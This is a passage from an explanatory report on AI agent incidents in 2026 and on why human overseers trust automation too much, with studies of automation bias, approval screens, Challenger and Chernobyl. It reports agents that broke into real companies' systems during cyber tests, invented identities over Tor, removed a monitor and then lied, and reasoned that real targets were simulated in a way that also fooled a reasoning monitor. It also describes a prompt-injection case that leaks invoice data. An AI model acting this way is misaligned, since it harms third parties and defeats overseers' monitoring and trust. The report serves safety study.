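| Anthropic's three other break-ins | From April | 24 July | By searching old transcripts after the Hugging Face attack |
| Haiku 4.5 sends the false tip | 18 July | 28 September | By a wider search of old transcripts |
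| Mythos 5 invents identities at UK AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | Through an alarm about traffic on Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from |
| An OpenAI model reaches the internet during training | September | Within 15 minutes | Through a live monitor |

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the September case, in which a member of staff began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived, while the run was still going. Where nobody was watching live, noticing an incident could take months. Neither of the two victim organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had noticed the break-in. The public therefore knows mostly about incidents that an operator looked for and chose to publish.

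### Counting them

The largest tally comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience with funding from UK AISI. It collects posts on X in which people describe AI systems that lied, ignored instructions or escaped their control. 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2026) gives 306 incidents for July, about 94% more than in June. Eastern Eye (2026) puts the total for 2026 at more than 1,600.

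Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026) explains how the Observatory produced an earlier set of six-month figures. Software collected the posts, a language model screened them, and further steps scored the remaining posts and removed duplicates. Of 183,420 posts that passed the first screening, 698 ended up as incidents, or about one in 263. Because so few were kept, wrongly keeping one more in every thousand of those 183,420 posts would have raised the total by 183, or about a quarter.

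The monthly count is the product of several things that nobody has measured separately:

reported incidents = agent tasks × incidents per task × share that people notice and post × share that the filter keeps

A doubling in July could mean that agents misbehaved twice as often per task, that people gave agents twice as much work, or that more users were watching for misbehaviour in the month when the Hugging Face attack made the news. The baseline is also a problem, because the last of the earlier six months had 319 incidents, slightly more than July. Unless the Observatory changed its method in between, July was a return to an earlier level, which does not fit the headline of the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

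The Observatory expects its figures to be too low. Most of this year's posts came from software developers, who are likely to notice when an agent deletes their files. Someone whose agent misreports a number may never find out. So the count is poor evidence of a trend, but it does show that such incidents also happen outside laboratories.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR drew 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, so the length of the list can't show how common such incidents are. Another 24 came from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, a split that probably reflects how much each company publishes.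 METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade how far each agent overstepped and how much it deceived, although seven cases come from that model's own system card.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent overstepped its bounds and was deceptive. METR found no case in which an agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. OpenAI's October cases come close to being counterexamples.

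Tests at least have a known number of runs, but the incident rates they give vary widely. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At UK AISI, the rate was 10 in 122 runs, or about one in 12. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those 10, in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, in 35 runs. The other five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7% at 95% confidence.

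UK AISI's rate is so much higher partly because its agents always had internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. The 10 runs were not independent, because later agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

### Was it the contractor?

Irregular gave its side in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The company had checked that its fictional target's name was not in use, but had missed a little-known real domain. The site lacked common protections, so most leading models could break into it easily, and Irregular sees nothing notable in what any particular model did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise argues that no model had decided to break out. It says that a faulty set-up misled the models, and they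 did what the exercise asked. Their developers had also switched off the filters that their products normally have.

Press coverage overstated the role of the contractor, Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* wrongly stated that all the incidents revealed by then involved Irregular's test environment. The Hugging Face attackers escaped from OpenAI's own environment, and UK AISI ran its own test. OpenAI's post of 4 August describes the UK AISI incident and one at Irregular separately. All four of Anthropic's break-ins, Meta's, and one of OpenAI's took place in Irregular's environments. The later cases of disabled monitoring happened in OpenAI's internal coding work.

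Irregular's own account also goes too far. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario and says the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue. But Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and a malicious Python package is unrelated to a name clash. The two accounts are consistent only if "issue" means the open internet connection.

### What the models did once they were out

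In July Anthropic leaned towards the configuration explanation, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It based this on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

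Anthropic changed its mind because of experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a chosen point in the original transcript, after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model wrote more about possible harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the results of single steps without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

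The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. The research model that had stopped on its own kept attacking in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, against roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This difference suggests that the faulty set-up was not the whole explanation. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate may be a poor guide to how they would behave on the real internet.

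The missing filters matter less than they seem to. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning also led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

Misconfiguration explains how the agents got out, and fixing it is the quickest way to prevent a repeat. It doesn't explain why a model took an action on weak evidence that the internet wasn't real, after noting that the action would be an attack if it were. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. UK AISI also found that the faulty prompt didn't fully explain the misbehavior, since in some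 runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

### How serious they were

All of these incidents are Deviations on Apollo Research's scale. Nobody has published a total cost, but a stolen database and malware on fifteen machines cost far less than $1.4 billion, and nothing suggests that any of the agents was hard to stop once someone noticed.

The Institute for Security and Technology placed the July and August incidents at Level 2 of its scale. Level 1 covers warning signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, while Level 2 covers isolated cases in production, or several research findings that point to the same kind of behaviour. Someone who prefers the configuration reading could argue for Level 1 because every run began as a test, but the companies whose systems the agents entered were not taking part in a test.

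The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* describes a looser test that US agencies adopted on 16 October. Under this test, a control incident occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the measures an operator has set to limit the task or ensure oversight. The two monitoring cases fit this definition well, although they did the least visible damage. Anthropic's break-ins fit less easily, because its instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

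### Evidence that would separate the two readings

If configuration is the main cause, closing the connection and stating the limits clearly should bring the rate close to zero for any model. If the models' tendencies matter more, similar behaviour should keep appearing in other settings whenever an agent meets an obstacle. Mythos Preview's use of the university server is one such case, since nobody had asked it to hack anything. But a few cases from companies that choose what to publish can't show how common the tendency is. Operators could provide better evidence by reporting incidents per million agent tasks, using the same search method every month.

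Outside investigators could test the companies' explanations directly. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators of the worst incidents to be able to analyse the models' training data. That could matter because Anthropic looked for a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in the model's training and didn't find one.

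The monitoring cases need a separate experiment. OpenAI doesn't know whether its agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring in particular, and says it is developing tests to find out. A simple test would give agents the same rewriting job many times, with a monitor missing from the model program in some runs and an equally important but unrelated component missing in others. If agents dropped the monitor more often than the other component, that would point to evasion. Equal rates would point to agents following instructions carelessly and too literally, which is less sinister but would still leave the security team without its alerts.

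## Why do people who supervise automatic systems trust them too much?

In the early 1980s, engineers were automating power stations, chemical plants and cockpits, partly because they thought human operators were unreliable. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who try to remove the operator still leave that person every task they can't work out how to automate. Most of what remains is watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and she argued that automation makes people worse at both.

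### The person left to watch

An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching automatic equipment may have become a novice again. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

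Taking over also requires knowing what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator just summoned by an alarm may have to act without that knowledge. Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

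Experiments have found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A control system may also compensate for a growing fault until it no longer can, which hides the fault while it is still easy to fix.

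Checking the machine's decisions is even harder. A company installs a computer because it makes some decisions better and faster than a person, then asks a person to check them. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge argued that if people have to follow the details, the computer must decide at a speed and by methods they can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. Few AI agents would meet that standard. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had to leave most of the transcript reading to other AI agents.

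Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, backed by other people's studies of machines that engineers understood fairly well, but pilots still recognise the problem. The Flight Safety Foundation reports a complaint from an aviation audience that the industry expects crews to fly manually when systems malfunction, but normally requires them to use automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing.

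### A surprise in the cockpit

Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings used the term "automation surprise" for cases in which the crew is surprised by something the automation does or fails to do. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports. They found the risk greatest when the system acts without a command immediately beforehand, the crew does not fully understand the system, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Pilots described these surprises with questions like "What is it doing now?"

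All three conditions were present on 6 July 2013, when Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, approached San Francisco too high. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what happened:

1. The pilot flying wanted to descend faster and selected a new autopilot mode. The aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, so the system began to climb.
2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
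3. This switched the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to keep a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.
4. He pointed the nose down. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that the autothrottle had changed mode.
5. The aircraft sank below its proper path and kept slowing. The crew tried to abort the landing from below 100 feet, but the aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway.

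Three of the 291 passengers died, according to Code7700's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*.

*Automation exceptions and flight path management* reports that each pilot told investigators he had believed the autothrottle would engage by itself and hold the speed. Cox, who wrote the paper and worked on the investigation for the NTSB, stresses that the automation worked as designed. Woods and Sarter had heard designers say the same after earlier accidents, usually as a reason to blame the crew. They thought blaming the crew and blaming automation as such were equally mistaken, and preferred to ask where coordination between the crew and the machine had broken down.

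That question is useful for understanding the HOLD mode, which the pilots had not asked for and did not understand, but less so for the last part of the approach, when the crew also failed to notice the falling airspeed. ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco* quotes the NTSB's acting chairman as saying the crew had relied too much on systems without fully understanding how they interacted.

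### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automatic system's output or actions without checking them enough. Complacency is a related lapse in which people stop watching a system closely because it has worked well so far. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes experiments on two kinds of mistake that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

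In one experiment, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automatic aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

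Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

But the aid was still worth having. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for the others. On the 88 events where the aid was right, it added about 11.2 correct responses, or 0.13 per event. On the 12 where it was wrong or silent, it cost about 6.2, or 0.52 per event. If people had gone on relying on it as much, the aid would have stopped being useful at a failure rate f where the gains equal the losses:

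0.13 × (1 − f) = 0.52 × f, so f = 0.2

An aid that failed on fewer than one event in five would have improved the average score while still causing mistakes that people without it seldom made. Whether such an aid is worth using depends on how serious those mistakes are, and in a cockpit one missed warning can matter more than a hundred prompt responses.

The aid announced 94% of events, but the students' average guess was about 81%. People can therefore rely on a system too much while underrating it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to make more mistakes of both kinds.

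Skitka's next experiment tested ways to reduce these errors. In it, 144 students flew with the aid, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and some learned that they had to. Others learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the aid also added the word "Verify" to every instruction.

Students trained about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training and 3.31 for those told that they must check. Adding a second person, telling students that they must check, and using the word "Verify" made no reliable difference. None of the measures, including the training, reduced the number of missed events, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This is probably because trained people can check an instruction they receive, but nothing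 reminds them to look when an instruction is missing.

Students have little at stake in such an experiment, but professionals make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more often and made fewer errors. This result comes only from a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

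### How strong is the illusion of control?

Operators might also trust a system because they overestimate their own power over it. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting a higher probability of personal success than the odds justify. She thought that people become overconfident when games of chance include features of games of skill, such as competition, choice and familiarity. In her best-known study, people paid a dollar for a lottery ticket. Those who had chosen their ticket later wanted almost nine dollars for it on average, while those who had been assigned one wanted about two.

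The claim that choosing makes people feel more likely to win, even when it doesn't change their odds, has not held up well. In 17 experiments with more than 10,000 participants, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) found that choosing rarely had this effect. When it seemed to, the reason was that some participants already believed that identical options were different.

A companion study by Langer and Jane Roth has held up better. It found that people who won often at the start of a purely random sequence thought they were better at predicting the outcomes. *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect online, although it was smaller than expected. The entry *Heads I win, tails it's chance* in FORRT's database of replications records mixed results for the team's second paper.

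The finding about early wins is more relevant to an operator, who may have stopped a system a few times in easy cases and concluded that it will always stop. But this is only an analogy, because the people in these experiments had no control, whereas an operator with a stop button has some and may be wrong about how much.

### Laws that require a human

Legislators often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that most depend on abilities people lack. In experiments, people follow bad advice from algorithms, override good advice, and are poor at telling the two apart. A law that relies on their oversight therefore gives false reassurance and makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty system. When something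 goes wrong, the official overseeing the system gets the blame, though the agency chose it and a company built it.

Green wanted agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that there is evidence the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is a good test of his argument. It requires developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that recognise people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two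 people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

Skitka's results only partly support these measures. Making people aware of the bias reduced one kind of error but not the other, and adding a second person did not help. But the second student in Skitka's pairs was also doing multiplication problems and looking at the same screen. Two people who check a match separately may do better.

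The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives regulators room to ask for evidence, but the article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. This is the gap Green describes. His argument is weaker as a reason to have no human at all, because an official who misses many errors may still catch some, and a person who wants to challenge a decision needs someone to talk to.

### Approving what agents do

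Many AI agents ask a person for approval before taking a consequential step. This avoids one problem Bainbridge described, because the person doesn't have to notice a change on a screen where little happens. But the request may not contain what the person needs to know.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An attacker has hidden instructions in a supplier's note, and these lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

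Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them in breach of the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval screen:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
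| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information clearly mattered. The advantage of the last screen over the full log is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the true difference could be anywhere from 19.7 points in the screen's favour to 3.8 points against it. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

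Real reviewers may well do worse than those in the experiment, where half the requests were harmful. Someone at work might approve hundreds of legitimate requests before a harmful one arrives. Context can also make a bad step look normal, as it may have done for the on-call staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue on 27 June.

Letting people set rules in advance is one way to reduce the number of requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In another group, a model let some actions through and referred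 the rest to the participant, who blocked 53.9%.

The third group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Fewer prompts did not make them more careful. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the groups differed in several ways and the study can't show which difference mattered.

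Yan's figures probably make people look a little too careless. In the group that had to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't asked for but many people would welcome. Without that action, the group blocked about 68%. But participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control, including those who had blocked the least. This suggests that feeling in control is poor evidence of being in control, and the participants' situation was closer to an operator's than Langer's lottery was.

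Outside experiments, many people stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User approval had played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. At the speeds in Hossain's experiment, reviewing 200 requests would take about 54 minutes with the short description and almost two hours with the best screen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software professionals give permissions, warns agent designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants, because it may reflect fatigue.

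### When people trust machines too little

People also reject good automation. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, reviews research suggesting that people penalise algorithms more harshly than they penalise other people for the same kinds of mistakes. In experiments from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make errors were less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

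So the same person may rely on a system too much while it seems to work and too little after a visible mistake. Trying to reduce overreliance can also make people rely on the system too little. Hossain's best screen, for example, also led people to approve slightly fewer legitimate requests.

Sometimes less human checking does no visible harm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer. Among the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues cautiously estimate that AI accounts for a rise of roughly 1.5 times. The share of changes that undid an earlier change did not rise.

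Over the same period, the share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an automatic reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's results therefore don't show that human checking kept up with AI. They could mean that the automatic reviewers did the job well, or that much of the earlier human review had caught little. They could also mean that people missed more faults, since a faulty change can't be undone until somebody finds the fault. He and colleagues claim only to have found no sign of a sudden fall in quality.

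Checking has similarly declined in public code where one person runs many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no trace of AI. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

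### When human checking works

The maintainer who rejected malicious code from a Mythos 5 agent in UK AISI's test was reviewing one change to a familiar project, could read the code, and had to agree before anything happened. A person asked to approve a command such as "python3 setup.py" has almost none of these advantages, since approving it runs whatever that file contains.

Supervisors also need enough time to respond. Bainbridge wrote that when a process can fail within seconds, the response must be automatic, and that if an automatic response is impossible and failure would be unacceptable, people should not build the process. When stopping does little harm, she recommended that the system stop itself. An operator of AI agents can often follow this advice, because pausing most tests and office tasks does little harm. A person can then take as long as necessary to decide whether to restart,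 which is much easier than deciding whether to interrupt.

People can also leave part of the checking to software and keep the harder cases for themselves. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracked which data had gone into each file. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of harmful steps, and blocking what it flagged cut one agent's harmful actions from 43.3% to 5.0%. The test scenarios differed from the ones the study's volunteers saw, so the figures don't prove that the monitor is better than a person. They suggest that a reviewer could spend more time on fewer requests, though someone would still have to check the monitor.

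Overseers also need practice at the work they oversee. Bainbridge suggested a period of manual control in each shift, or regular time on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also noted that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

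An operator can test how well reviewers catch harmful requests by planting some among the real ones. Airport security software already does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail on purpose to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. But an operator can avoid most of this loss of trust by revealing each planted request as soon as the reviewer has decided. If reviewers approve 11 of 20 planted requests, the operator has a rough estimate of how often they miss harmful ones.

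## How do organisations come to assume control they have not tested?

An operator can use planted requests to find out how often individual reviewers make mistakes, but they are less useful for judging a whole organisation, which can become overconfident even when nearly everyone in it is capable and means well. Official investigators studied two such cases in detail after NASA lost the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Soviet nuclear industry lost a reactor at Chernobyl, both in 1986.

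### Damage that came to look normal

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

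Engineers had known for years before the Challenger disaster that hot gas was eroding the space shuttle's O-rings. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why competent people had kept approving flights. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham et al., 2026) summarises her answer, a process she called normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage that broke the safety rules, recorded it openly and judged the risk acceptable. When the shuttle came home safely, their judgement seemed to be confirmed, so the next flight with similar damage was easier to approve. Meanwhile, the launch schedule kept slipping. NASA had once required its people to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 anyone who objected had to show that it was unsafe.

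Vaughan thought the people who approved the Challenger launch sincerely believed it was safe. She contrasted this with the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers knowingly trade safety for the schedule.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission, said that NASA had either deliberately misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

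The flight record couldn't justify the managers' figure. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss, but if the engineers were right, the chance of such a record was still

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

The record was therefore almost as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before the programme ended in 2011.

Some of those 24 flights had come back with damaged seals. On one flight, a seal had eroded to a third of the depth at which a seal failed in tests, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant something was wrong. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, he thought officials had fooled themselves by taking the damage as a sign of resilience, and he compared them to people who play Russian roulette and take comfort from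 surviving the first shot.

### A safety test on a reactor that few people understood

The operators at Chernobyl were running a safety test on the night the reactor exploded. They wanted to know whether a turbine that had lost its steam supply could briefly keep the cooling pumps running as it spun down.

Water flowing through the reactor carried heat away but also absorbed some of the neutrons that sustained the chain reaction. When more of the water turned to steam, the reaction could speed up and make still more steam, an effect engineers call a positive void coefficient. The effect was stronger when few control rods, which absorb neutrons, were in the core. The emergency shutdown lowered the rods into the core, but below each rod hung a length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water. As a fully raised rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel,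 so the shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety advisers known as INSAG-7, describes who had known about these dangers. The shutdown flaw had come to light in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The reactor's chief design engineer told other plants about it and promised changes to the design but made none, and the plants did not adopt the recommended precautions. Many people in the industry thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had also pointed to weaknesses in the design, but Chernobyl's staff did not know what had caused it.

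The operators knew a rule that the core should always contain the equivalent of at least 15 control rods. They thought its purpose was to help them spread the power evenly, and didn't know that breaking it made the steam effect more dangerous. The computer that calculated the equivalent number of rods was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

The test plan at Chernobyl called for a power of 700 megawatts, but the power fell to 30 and the operators could raise it only to 200. They changed the plan during the test and continued with almost all the control rods raised. As the turbine slowed, so did the pumps, more water boiled, and the power began to rise. The emergency shutdown that followed was probably a decisive factor in the explosion, although the advisers thought nobody might ever know for certain. Two workers died that night and 28 more people died of radiation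 sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

Chernobyl is an unusually plain example of assumed control. The operators relied on the shutdown system as a last resort, but no independent body had ever examined the state the reactor was in that night. The international advisers who reviewed the accident still blamed the operators for improvising instead of stopping the test to think. Their larger criticism was that the whole industry, from designers to regulators, lacked what they called a safety culture.

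The advisers had also been overconfident. In 1986 they accepted the Soviet experts' account without trying to construct another. That account blamed the operators for breaking rules and did not mention the shutdown flaw. By 1992 the advisers knew that some of the supposed violations, such as running the reactor below 700 megawatts, had broken no rule. This is a good reason to be cautious about early accounts of AI incidents, most of which come from the companies responsible.

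NASA's managers had heard the warning and learned to discount it, whereas Chernobyl's operators never received the crucial facts. Vaughan called this second problem structural secrecy, in which information does not reach the people who need it because an organisation divides up its work, even if nobody is hiding anything. In the Soviet Union, people probably were hiding things as well. OpenAI had a version of structural secrecy before the July attack, when the leaders who handled the server outage did not know about the message board their colleagues had seen.

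### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known pessimistic theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings, and the operators' training had not covered that combination of faults. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems will sooner or later have a catastrophe, however well people run them. Their parts interact in complex ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another so quickly that people have little time to intervene. Several small failures can therefore combine before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

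Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, including aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and the power grid. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich describes the habits they found. Staff in these high-reliability organisations treat small failures as symptoms of larger ones and distrust simple explanations. They watch front-line operations closely, practise improvising, and in a crisis let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. Dietterich argues that an AI system in a high-risk setting, together with the people around it, must work this way too.

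Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also rejects the idea that accidents are inevitable. Her testimony in MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes how the US Navy used to lose a submarine every two or three years. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy began a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. The *Scorpion* sank in 1968, although Leveson said the Navy had lost no submarines since the programme began. The submarine had not yet gone through the full programme, so the example still supports her view.

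Neither theory is easy to test. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations with good records, and a good record can be partly luck, as the shuttle's was. US nuclear weapons have never detonated by accident, but the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of alarming near misses in their history. Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because a complex system without an accident may simply not have had one yet. Perrow did not think every disaster was a normal accident. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger note that he attributed some to serious failures of management. By that standard, *Challenger* and Chernobyl are weak evidence that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, because in both cases someone had found the fault beforehand and a fairly simple response was available, such as waiting for warmer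 weather or keeping more rods in the core.

Applied to AI developers, the two theories suggest different expectations:

| Question | Normal accidents | High reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers will have serious incidents? | Careful ones too, especially if they run many fast, connected agents | Mainly those whose staff ignore small anomalies |
| What will more monitoring do? | Catch some problems, but add parts that can interact in new ways | Prevent most serious incidents, if staff act on alerts |
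| What should developers change? | Separate the systems, slow them down, or do without them | Train staff, investigate near misses and let front-line staff stop the work |

The incidents of 2026 fit both Perrow's account and that of high-reliability researchers. A server for software packages unexpectedly connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. But OpenAI's staff also saw the early signs, and high-reliability researchers would say that was the time to act. A fairer test of the two accounts would compare several developers' rates of serious incidents over some years and record how each handled minor ones.

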